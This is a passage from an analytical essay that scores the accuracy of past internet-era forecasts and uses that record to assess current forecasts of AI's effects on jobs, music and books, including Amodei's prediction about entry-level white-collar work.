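| Forrester | 2000–01 | 5 | All digital publishing earns $7.8 billion | R | W | W | P |
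| Forrester | 2000 | 5 | Book publishers lose $1.5 billion | W | W | W | W |
| Forrester | 2010 | 5 | E-books earn almost $3 billion | R | R | R | P |
| Negroponte | 2010 | 5 | Digital books dominate | R | W | W | V |
| Houle | 2010 | 15 | E-books are 75% of books sold | R | W | W | V |
| PwC | 2012 | 4 | E-books take half of consumer spending | W | W | W | W |
| Forrester | 2000 | 5 | Independent musicians gain $1 billion | P | W | W | P |
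| Forrester | 2000 | 5 | Independent authors gain $1.3 billion | P | W | W | W |
| Anderson | 2004 | – | People buy more works that shops don't stock | R | V | V | R |
| Anderson | 2004–06 | – | Niche works together outsell hits | P | P | V | P |
| Kelly | 2008 | – | An artist can live on 1,000 true fans | P | V | V | P |
| Kelly | 2008 | – | More artists live partly on direct payments | R | V | V | R |
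| Dyson | 1995 | – | Advertising covers most costs of news | P | R | V | P |
| Nielsen | 1998 | 2 | Most sites charge micropayments | W | W | W | W |
| Negroponte | 1998 | 1 | Micropayment systems spread rapidly | W | V | W | V |
| Nielsen | 2000 | – | Free, advertising-funded sites disappear | W | V | V | W |
| Shirky | 2000 | – | Micropayments fail, bundles win | R | V | V | P |
| Odlyzko | 2003 | – | Micropayments stay minor | R | V | V | R |
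| Meyer | 2004 | 39 | Daily newspaper reading falls towards zero | R | N | N | V |
| Sanger | 2001 | 7 | Wikipedia nears 100,000 articles | R | W | R | V |
| Goldman | 2005 | 5 | Spam destroys Wikipedia | W | V | W | W |
| Goldman | 2005 | 5 | Wikipedia gives up open editing | P | V | R | P |
| Goldman | 2006 | 4 | Unpaid editors become scarcer | R | V | R | P |
| Benkler | 2006 | 5 | Peer production leads the web | V | V | V | P |
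| Carr | 2006 | 5 | Paid work leads the web | V | V | V | P |
| Odlyzko | 1994 | 16 | Electronic journals become dominant | R | V | R | P |
| Odlyzko | 1994 | 20 | Expensive journals disappear | W | V | W | W |
| Odlyzko | 1994 | – | An article can cost under $1,000 | R | R | V | R |
| Harnad | 1994 | – | Authors' posting makes the literature free | P | V | V | P |
| Harnad | 1994 | – | Publishers collect a quarter of the old cost in advance | P | P | V | P |

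### Counting the marks

The hit rate below is the share of scored forecasts that were fully right. "Not scored" covers forecasts that were too vague to score and those whose date has not come.

| Point | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Not scored | Hit rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 27 | 21 | 13 | 2 | 44% | 32–57% |
| Size | 5 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 21% | 9–41% |
| Timing | 14 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 38% | 24–54% |
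| Mechanism | 8 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 15% | 7–28% |

The last column gives a range for each rate, because the number of forecasts is small. Each range comes from adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, recalculating the rate, and going two standard errors either side of it. For size, 5 out of 24 becomes 7 out of 28, or 25%. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 28), about 8 percentage points, so the range is 9% to 41%. If the forecasts were a random sample, ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

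The forecasts in the table are not a random sample. They include only those that somebody published and somebody else recorded, which favours bold claims by well-known people. They also aren't independent, because one Forrester analyst's mistake can make several of them wrong. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows. Some of the marks were also generous. Five of the 14 "right" marks for timing come from the 2008 Pew and Elon survey, where the mark covers only the part of a claim that came true. Without the survey, the hit rate for timing drops to 9 out of 31, or 29%.

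Forecasters did best at predicting the direction of change, though guessing at random would also do fairly well. Excluding partial marks, they were right 27 times and wrong 13 times, or 68% right, with a likely range of 52% to 80%. That is probably better than chance, but not by much, since several of the 27 correct forecasts were only that a market starting near zero would grow.

The median delay factor is about 2.4, counting outcomes that have not happened by 2026 as slower than any that have. Half the dated forecasts needed at least 2.4 times as long as the forecaster allowed, for example 12 years instead of five. The median would be about 1.7 if three unfulfilled forecasts that are not yet at twice their allotted time, such as Houle's for e-books, came true tomorrow.

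About 15 of the 20 forecasts marked wrong on timing had still not come true in 2026, and most of them probably never will. People often defend a failed forecast as right but early, and this fits Andersen's e-book forecast, which came true seven years late.

### Types of forecaster

Research firms, consultants and one investment bank got the direction right in 11 of their 18 forecasts. This count leaves out TERA, which worked for an anti-piracy campaign. Academic researchers, including Odlyzko while he was at Bell Laboratories, got the direction right in 6 of 14. The likely ranges for the two success rates are 38–80% and 21–68%, so the difference could easily be luck. The firms also had easier questions, since most of them were forecasting the growth of something new.

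The firms got the size right in 3 of 14 forecasts, and everyone else did in 2 of 10. Only 3 of the researchers' 15 forecasts gave a figure that anyone could check, so few of them could be wrong about size.

The table has too few forecasts by activists or for trade bodies to compare either group with other forecasters. Barlow, who made two, is the only full-time campaigner, and TERA's forecast is the only one made for a trade body.

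### Errors that seem to repeat

Many forecasters correctly predicted a technology but misjudged how anyone would make money from it. Goldstein and Bowie both expected music on demand, but Goldstein thought listeners would pay for each order and Bowie thought copyright would be gone. Odlyzko correctly predicted that journals would move online but wrongly expected their publishers to shrink. HSE University in Moscow reports a similar pattern from a 2026 study of Japanese expert forecasts about transport. Alexey Sukharev, one of its researchers, suggested that experts often got the medium term wrong because they could not tell which of several similar technologies, such as battery and hydrogen cars, would succeed commercially.

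The e-book forecasts of 2000 don't fit this pattern, because e-books then lacked a good reading device. Other forecasters correctly predicted how the business would work. In 2000 Shirky expected subscriptions and bundles, and in 2002 Microsoft engineers wrote that sellers would have to compete with free copies on convenience and price.

Forrester's music forecasts were more accurate on the digital share than on total sales, but the forecasts for books showed the opposite pattern. Houle's forecast of the e-book share was far too high, and the best e-book forecast was Forrester's 2010 figure for total sales. A share forecast can also be roughly right even though the market collapses, as Forrester's was for digital music and Dyson's was for newspaper advertising.

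Barlow, Odlyzko and Forrester all underestimated how well established companies would adapt. Copyright owners won new laws, journal publishers sold bundles, and record labels licensed their catalogues to streaming services. Newspapers were an exception. Dyson expected advertising to go on paying for news, but it mostly stopped. The difference may be that record labels kept their copyrights and journals kept their reputations, while newspapers had mainly sold access to local readers, which advertisers could soon buy elsewhere. That explanation is a guess, made after the fact from a handful of industries.

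Forecasters also tended to expect the internet to remove middlemen, when it mostly brought in new ones. Forrester thought musicians would sell directly to fans, and Kelly hoped they would, but Spotify, YouTube and Amazon now stand between most creators and their audiences. The State of AI Report lists picking "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" among its own errors, and Carr made a similar one with his arts fee, which music services ended up collecting. Some people did expect new middlemen. Goldstein imagined a central store, Anderson said the big money was in aggregation, and in 2000 the American book publishers feared that an outsider would set the standards for e-books, as Amazon later did.

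The effect of a forecaster's own interest is harder to judge. Several errors suited the forecaster's interests. Barlow wanted weaker copyright and predicted its collapse, Harnad and Odlyzko wanted free journals and expected them too soon, and TERA's client wanted tougher laws against piracy. Yet Goldman had no stake in Wikipedia's failure and was wrong anyway, and Anderson, who had a book to sell, was right that demand for obscure works would grow. The best evidence that interest matters is probably a single paper by Microsoft engineers, which went against their employer's interest and was right.

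John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, argues that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcomes. Congress passed only part of the plan that Samuelson had warned against, so her forecast may be only "partly right" because her warning helped, though nobody can show that it did.

### What wider studies found

*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviews in detail eight Pew and Elon questions about 2020 and includes new interviews with some of the experts. It leaves out the 2007–08 question about copy controls, so it does not assess the scenario in the table above.

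The review reports how the experts split on seven of the questions. On five, the majority was between 51% and 57%, so the experts were too evenly divided to have made much of a forecast. The two large majorities are a better test, and neither forecast held up especially well. In the 2009–10 survey, 81% agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued for that view, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. In the 2005–06 survey, 72% expected much more responsive governments and businesses. The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes said he was surprised by how slowly that change had come.

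The largest study of technology forecasts began as work for the Pentagon. Its 2012 version collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion. In a journal article from the same project, Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Forecast events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later.

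The results for the 63 forecasts differ from that study's on two points. Almost all the timing errors were in one direction, with outcomes coming later than forecast. Sanger's forecast for Wikipedia is the only one in the table where the outcome came much sooner than forecast. Forecasts with short horizons were also no more likely to be on time. Those of five years or less were on time 6 times out of 23, against 7 out of 13 for longer ones, or 2 out of 7 without the 2008 survey. The likely reason is that people usually published five-year forecasts about the internet because they expected something dramatic.

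In the 2018 follow-up, which covered only forecasts of ten years or more, Mullins found that how far ahead a forecast looked had no effect on its success. About 34% succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Method mattered much more. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 38 times out of 80, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 10 times out of 61.

Expert opinion was right 16% of the time, which casts doubt on the study's claim that every method beat an uninformed guess, estimated to succeed 21% of the time. With so few forecasts, that gap may be chance. The claim rests on a statistical test that assumed each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for evidence that it was worse. No method did badly enough to fail, but that doesn't show that they were all better than guessing.

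Accuracy also varies by subject. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's computer and communication forecasts correct, far above the rate for their full list of 100 innovations. Fye and colleagues also found computer forecasts more accurate than most. The 63 forecasts are nearly all about computers, but far fewer than 80% of them were right. This is probably because Kahn and Wiener listed inventions, while most of the 63 are about prices, laws and incomes, which are closer to the economic forecasts that did worst in Mullins's study.

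The highest overall rate is for forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put it at 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. The figure comes from *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, in which experts gave 1990s forecasts about 2020 an average accuracy rating of 0.76. An average rating gives credit for near misses, so it doesn't mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. Armies also buy weapons over decades, so a forecaster in 1995 could see many of the 2020 models in development.

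### Karnofsky and Luu

Two reviews from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about famous futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky reported on a study he had commissioned from Arb Research. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought about the future but were not famous for being right about it. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's were right.

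Dan Luu, a programmer, graded the accuracy of predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, while others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to grade. Luu then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits could bias the result. One of them, the software engineer Steve Yegge, scored about 50% on nine predictions about his own industry. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything.

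Part of the gap comes from differences between the samples. People get onto lists of famous futurists by making startling claims, which usually turn out to be wrong. The writers in Karnofsky's sample also made many modest predictions, such as Clarke's that the first spacecraft to study other planets would be unmanned.

The way predictions were marked explains more of the difference in scores. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned one based on the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's percentages also leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Counting those as failures lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu's rules were stricter, though he still gave credit when a prediction came true for a reason other than the one its author gave. A widely repeated claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions came true cites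 a list on Wikipedia. Luu marked the same list and got 7%.

The 63 forecasts show how far the rules alone can move a result.

| Rule for success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly right on direction | 48 of 61 | 79% |
| Right on direction | 27 of 61 | 44% |
| Right on direction and on time | 7 of 37 | 19% |
| Right on direction, on time and for the stated reason | 1 of 30 | 3% |

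The one success in the last row is Veronis Suhler's forecast that little would happen to e-books for four years. Under the loosest rule, these forecasters do about as well as the military forecasters, and under the strictest they do as well as Kaku.

Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, and he bases his verdict of "fine" on how hard the predictions were. Arb rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Luu cared more about whether anyone should plan around such predictions. Readers who have to act by a particular date have good reason to prefer his standard, and for them the most relevant figure in the table is 19%.

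## Forecasts of AI's effects on knowledge work

Knowledge work is paid work that consists mostly of handling information, such as programming, accounting, law or journalism. Most current forecasts of AI's effects on it are for future dates, so nobody can check them yet. But several include figures that will be easy to check, the dates for a few older forecasts have passed, and there is now some evidence about jobs, music and books.

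### The Chicago survey

The fullest set of forecasts is in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

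Respondents first forecast what they expected, then forecast the same outcomes assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance programmer and paralegal. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

The table gives each group's median forecasts for the United States, with the forecasts for rapid progress in brackets. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

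| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 61.0% (59.1%) | 58.3% (55.0%) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 61.1% (60.0%) | 60.0% (54.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 62.0% (59.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 62.0% (60.6%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |

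These forecasts are moderate. Growth of 2.5% is barely above the recent rate, though most official forecasts are nearer 2%. Much of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. To estimate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' participation forecasts for 2050 under slow AI progress (59.2%) and rapid AI progress (55.0%). The 4.2-point gap is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million. The economists also expected white-collar occupations to grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 21.0% in 2030. They expected that share to stay roughly the same even if AI progressed rapidly.

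Their main reason was that AI's effects would take time. They wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of power and chips would slow AI too. The economists were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey team's summary, gives the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%.

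The survey warrants caution. The team contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the team's list of well-known names. The survey also displayed past data prominently, which may have led respondents to give answers closer to the trend.

The survey's slow case for 2030 already looks too slow for software. In it, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the best public models complete half of test tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The two measures don't match exactly, because the survey also required AI to be as cheap and reliable as a person.

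### Why economists disagree about jobs

Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about how AI will affect the economy than about how fast AI will progress. About 84% of the total spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from economists expecting different growth from the same AI progress, and only 0.3% came from different views of how likely rapid progress was. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 39.7% of the spread, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.2%.

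Tom Cunningham, an economist, concluded the opposite in 2025, and the method favours the survey team's answer. Two people can both choose "rapid" while imagining very different AI systems, and the calculation then treats their disagreement as one about economics. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate cases, which hides any disagreement about which of the two is more likely.

Still, it is easy to see how people who agree about AI can disagree about jobs. Suppose AI lets each accountant do *k* times as much work, and the price of accounts falls by the same factor. If customers respond by buying *k* to the power *e* times as many accounts, then:

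jobs after ÷ jobs before = k^(e−1)

If accountants become ten times as productive and *e* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.32 and about two-thirds of the jobs disappear. If *e* is 1.2, the ratio is 1.58 and employment grows by more than half. The formula assumes that wages are the only cost and that firms pass all the savings on to customers, but it shows that forecasting employment requires knowing *e* as well as what AI can do, and nobody knows *e* for most knowledge work.

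### Warnings from industry and from creators

The best-known forecast about office jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In Axios' scenario, companies would stop creating jobs and filling vacancies, then replace existing staff "almost overnight". Amodei's company sells the technology, so his forecast also advertises it. But he suggested taxing AI companies' revenue and said he wanted governments to prepare. If his warning leads them to do so, it could help prevent the job losses he forecast.

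His position has since shifted back and forth. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May he was arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and produce ten times as much. This implicitly assumes that *e* is about 1. In June he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

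Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) sets out three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI has about the same economic effect as the internet and makes the American economy 1.6% larger than it would otherwise be. In the middle one, output is 8.3% larger. Unemployment rises to 4.6% in the middle scenario and to nearly 12% in the most extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The company's own model therefore reaches the bottom of Amodei's 10–20% range only in the extreme scenario, where AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself. Anthropic's economists gave no probabilities for the scenarios. Some reviewers thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one understated effects already visible in the data.

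Consultants at McKinsey expect slower change. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new jobs over the next decade, and that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

The main forecast for creators comes from CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect authors' royalties. In December 2024 it published a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy, which put 24% of music creators' income and 21% of audiovisual creators' income at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. Like TERA's forecast of jobs lost to piracy, it measures losses against what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The forecast could therefore be right whether royalties rise or fall. If music royalties would have grown by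 5% a year without AI, losing 24% would leave them about 8% below their 2024 level in 2028, but if they would have grown by 8% a year, the same loss would leave them 3% above it.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Uncertainty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISAC, December 2024 | 4 years, to 2028 | Music creators earn 24% less, and audiovisual creators 21% less, than without AI | None |
| Amodei, May 2025 | 1 to 5 years, to 2030 | Entry-level white-collar jobs halve and unemployment reaches 10–20% | None |
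| Economists in the Chicago survey, March 2026 | 4 years, to 2030 | Growth of 2.5% a year, participation of 61.0%, unemployment of 5.0% | Ranges, such as 1.0–4.0% for growth |
| The same economists | 24 years, to 2050 | Growth of 2.5% a year, participation of 58.3%, unemployment of 5.0% | Ranges |
| McKinsey, September 2026 | 10 years, to 2036 | 6 to 16 million American workers have to change jobs | A range with no probability |

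### Two forecasts already due

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten years.

Hinton was partly right about what the machines could do. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists in a controlled test. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025. That year *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he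 had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In January 2025, Axios quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could work as a mid-level engineer. By METR's measure, AI in March 2025 could finish a task of about one hour, which is well short of an engineer's job. A model that can finish a 27-hour task could more plausibly do that job, so the forecast probably came true about a year late.

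| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, November 2016 | 5 years, to 2021 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | Partly right | Too vague to score | Right | Too vague to score |
| Hinton, November 2016 | 5 years, to 2021 | Hospitals need no new radiologists | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Wrong |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | 1 year, to 2025 | AI works as a mid-level software engineer | Right | Too vague to score | Partly right | Too vague to score |

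The rating of "right" for Hinton's timing applies only to mammograms and a few similar tasks. The rating of Zuckerberg's forecast depends on what a mid-level engineer does, which he did not define.

### The missing office workers

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 implies. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

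The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend line. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, got twice that number by using a somewhat different group of industries and projecting forward their growth from 2015 to 2019, which were good years for hiring.

The report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is firmer than its findings. Its researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the gap. The timing supports that caution. Employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, and companies can't have replaced many people with a product that was a few weeks old. But these industries have kept producing more with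 fewer workers, which looks more like automation than like the decline of newspapers, which lost jobs because they lost income.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who measured Amazon's long tail, found with two colleagues that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations were little affected. This is better evidence of AI's effect than a national total, because an economy-wide slump should hit exposed and unexposed occupations alike. But AI may not explain the whole decline, because employers who are cutting back usually stop hiring juniors first, and companies had hired heavily in some exposed occupations, such as programming, during the pandemic.

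Karger and colleagues point to other research that makes AI's role less clear. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but its size was not clearly related to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms using it should have cut back more. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had barely changed.

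The evidence on pay is no clearer. Davis found that wages in highly exposed industries had not fallen. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude. It found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers, a group that chatbots are unlikely to affect most. Their wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and the end of that surge may explain the decline.

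Unemployment shows the least effect. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found it had not risen faster among workers in exposed jobs than among others, though hiring of young people in those jobs had slowed. Anthropic's researchers had earlier said to watch for unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the most exposed quarter of occupations, which had not happened by March, according to Fortune (2026). But unemployment is a poor test of Amodei's forecast, because a graduate who can't find an office job and works in a shop counts as employed.

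Job advertisements do not suggest that half of entry-level jobs are about to disappear. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Fortune (2026) reports that PwC counted 11 million early-career postings worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, though such counts also rise as more employers advertise online.

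AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations. None of these studies can show how much of the white-collar gap is due to AI, and the Danish result is a serious reason for doubt.

### Tracks and books

In music, AI is clearly the cause of the new supply, because it generated the tracks. Deezer said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from 50,000 a year earlier, and that they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet they account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, played by bots to collect royalties. If that still holds, people listening to AI tracks could account for less than 0.5% of all streams.

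The study for CISAC forecast that AI music would bring in about 20% of streaming services' music revenue by 2028, so demand for it would have to grow very quickly. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so its figures may understate demand on services that do neither. The figures also don't cover the libraries that sell background music for advertisements and videos, where buyers care less who wrote a piece. CISAC's study forecast that AI would take about 60% of that market.

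Joel Waldfogel, the economist who had tested whether Napster reduced the quality of new music, studied new books on Amazon with Imke Reimers. They found that the number released each month roughly tripled after language models became available, and that the average new book was worse. But some books below the very top of each category were better than their earlier equivalents, so readers may have gained a little. AI is the most likely cause of the extra books, since nothing else made writing one so much easier in those years. The study is weaker evidence about authors' earnings, because most of the additional books sell very few copies.

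### Amodei's forecast and the old record

Amodei named a direction, a size and a date. Of the 63 old forecasts, 20 can be scored on all three, and two of those were fully right. Both were by Forrester, one for digital music in 2007 and one for e-books in 2015. Someone who knew nothing about AI might therefore start by giving Amodei's forecast a 10% chance of being fully right, though with so few cases the likely range is about 1% to 32%.

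The hit rates are higher for the separate points, at 44% for direction, 21% for size and 38% for timing. Forecasts were right on both direction and timing 19% of the time, which is a fair starting probability for the weaker claim that entry-level white-collar jobs will shrink noticeably by 2030.

The old forecasts also give a rough idea of the delay. Multiplying the predicted five years by the median delay factor of 2.4 gives 12 years, which moves the date from May 2030 to May 2037. The lower estimate of 1.7 gives late 2033. Neither date is a forecast that the jobs will disappear by then, since most of the old forecasts that missed their dates have still not come true.

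The evidence so far would lower the 10% slightly. If half of entry-level jobs disappeared at a steady rate over five years, the number would fall by 13% a year, and by about 19% between May 2025 and November 2026. Nothing in the employment or hiring figures suggests a fall that large. But Axios described the change as coming suddenly, after a period in which little seemed to happen, so a slow start doesn't refute the forecast.

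### Whether the internet is a fair comparison

The internet's record arguably tells us little about AI. In the first section's example, the internet removed the $1 cost of pressing each disc, whereas AI could reduce the $100,000 cost of recording the album, much of which pays people for skilled work. Newspapers lost advertisers to the internet, but they still needed someone to attend the county board meeting and write the story. An AI system can draft the story from a recording, so even publishers whose income held steady could cut reporters.

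AI is also improving much faster than the products in the old forecasts did. Someone who disliked the e-book readers of 2000 had to wait seven years for the Kindle. According to METR, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would go from 27-hour tasks to 80-hour tasks, or two weeks of full-time work, in less than six months. Office workers already have the computers they need to use these models. An objection that AI can't yet do some part of a job may be out of date within a year.

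But forecasting from task length has limits. If the same trend continued until the end of 2030, models would be completing tasks that would take a person about 335,000 hours, or 160 years of full-time work. Either the trend will slow down, or the world will have changed so much that the histories of the internet and electricity won't help us predict AI's effects.

The best reply is that people have to adopt the technology, and customers, managers and courts don't work faster just because the software improves. Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that what people use AI for can differ from what it can do in principle, because use depends on cost, access to data, rules and whether anyone trusts the output. Surveys of AI researchers also imply a gap between capability and adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report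 from the RAND research organisation, gives 2047 as the median date by which researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the survey questions probably explains part of that 69-year gap, and both dates are much earlier than in the previous survey, the second by 48 years.

Law also slows adoption. American copyright protects only work with a human author, so a studio that generated an entire film with AI could not stop others from copying it. Record companies sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in 2024, and by the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner with both, in deals that included licences. Copyright owners similarly moved from lawsuits to licences with streaming.

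The reply works well for radiology, where a doctor has to sign the report, and for music, where listeners are attached to particular singers. It is weaker for work that a company buys in bulk and can check easily, such as answering routine customer questions or writing code that has to pass a test. The record of early internet forecasts is probably a fair guide to how slowly laws, business models and incomes adjust, but a delay factor of 2.4 is probably much too high for forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

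### A forecast that could fail

Amodei's January 2026 version, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A disrupted job could be one that has disappeared, one that pays less, or one whose tasks have changed, as when a trainee lawyer checks a chatbot's drafts. If changed tasks count, the forecast may already be true. "White-collar" is almost as vague. The Chicago survey put such occupations at about 20% of the labour force, while Anthropic's economists class 62% of workers as knowledge workers.

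Lee's advice is to specify the outcome, the group of people and the date. A public data source is also necessary. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, used an index from the jobs website Indeed, which is free and covers 55 sectors, but it counts advertisements and doesn't separate junior posts from senior ones. The American government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, records people's ages and occupations, so it suits this forecast better. One possible version is:

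> The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 who work in management, professional or office occupations will be at least 50% lower in 2030 than in 2025, comparing annual averages from the Current Population Survey. Probability: __%.

Under the rules in the first section, the forecast would be right on size if the share fell by between 37.5% and 62.5%, and partly right if it fell by any other amount of 25% or more. If the share took until 2035 to halve, the forecast would be partly right on timing. Age is an imperfect stand-in for "entry-level", but using it would avoid later disputes about which workers count.

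The cause of a fall in employment is harder to establish. The forecaster could choose a published ranking of occupations by exposure to AI before the outcome is known. If young people's employment then fell by 50% in the most exposed quarter of occupations and by 10% in the least exposed, AI could explain up to 40 of the 50 points, and the forecast would be right about the cause. This test is only approximate, because graduates who took less exposed jobs would raise employment there and make AI's effect look larger than it was.

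Without a number in the blank, nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast. It would help to give separate probabilities for falls of at least 10% and 25%, because a 30% fall would be a disaster for young graduates but would count as a failed forecast on the 50% question. The 2027 averages would provide the first useful check. If the share were falling steadily to half, it would be about 24% below its 2025 level by then. A forecaster who expects a sudden drop later should say so now.
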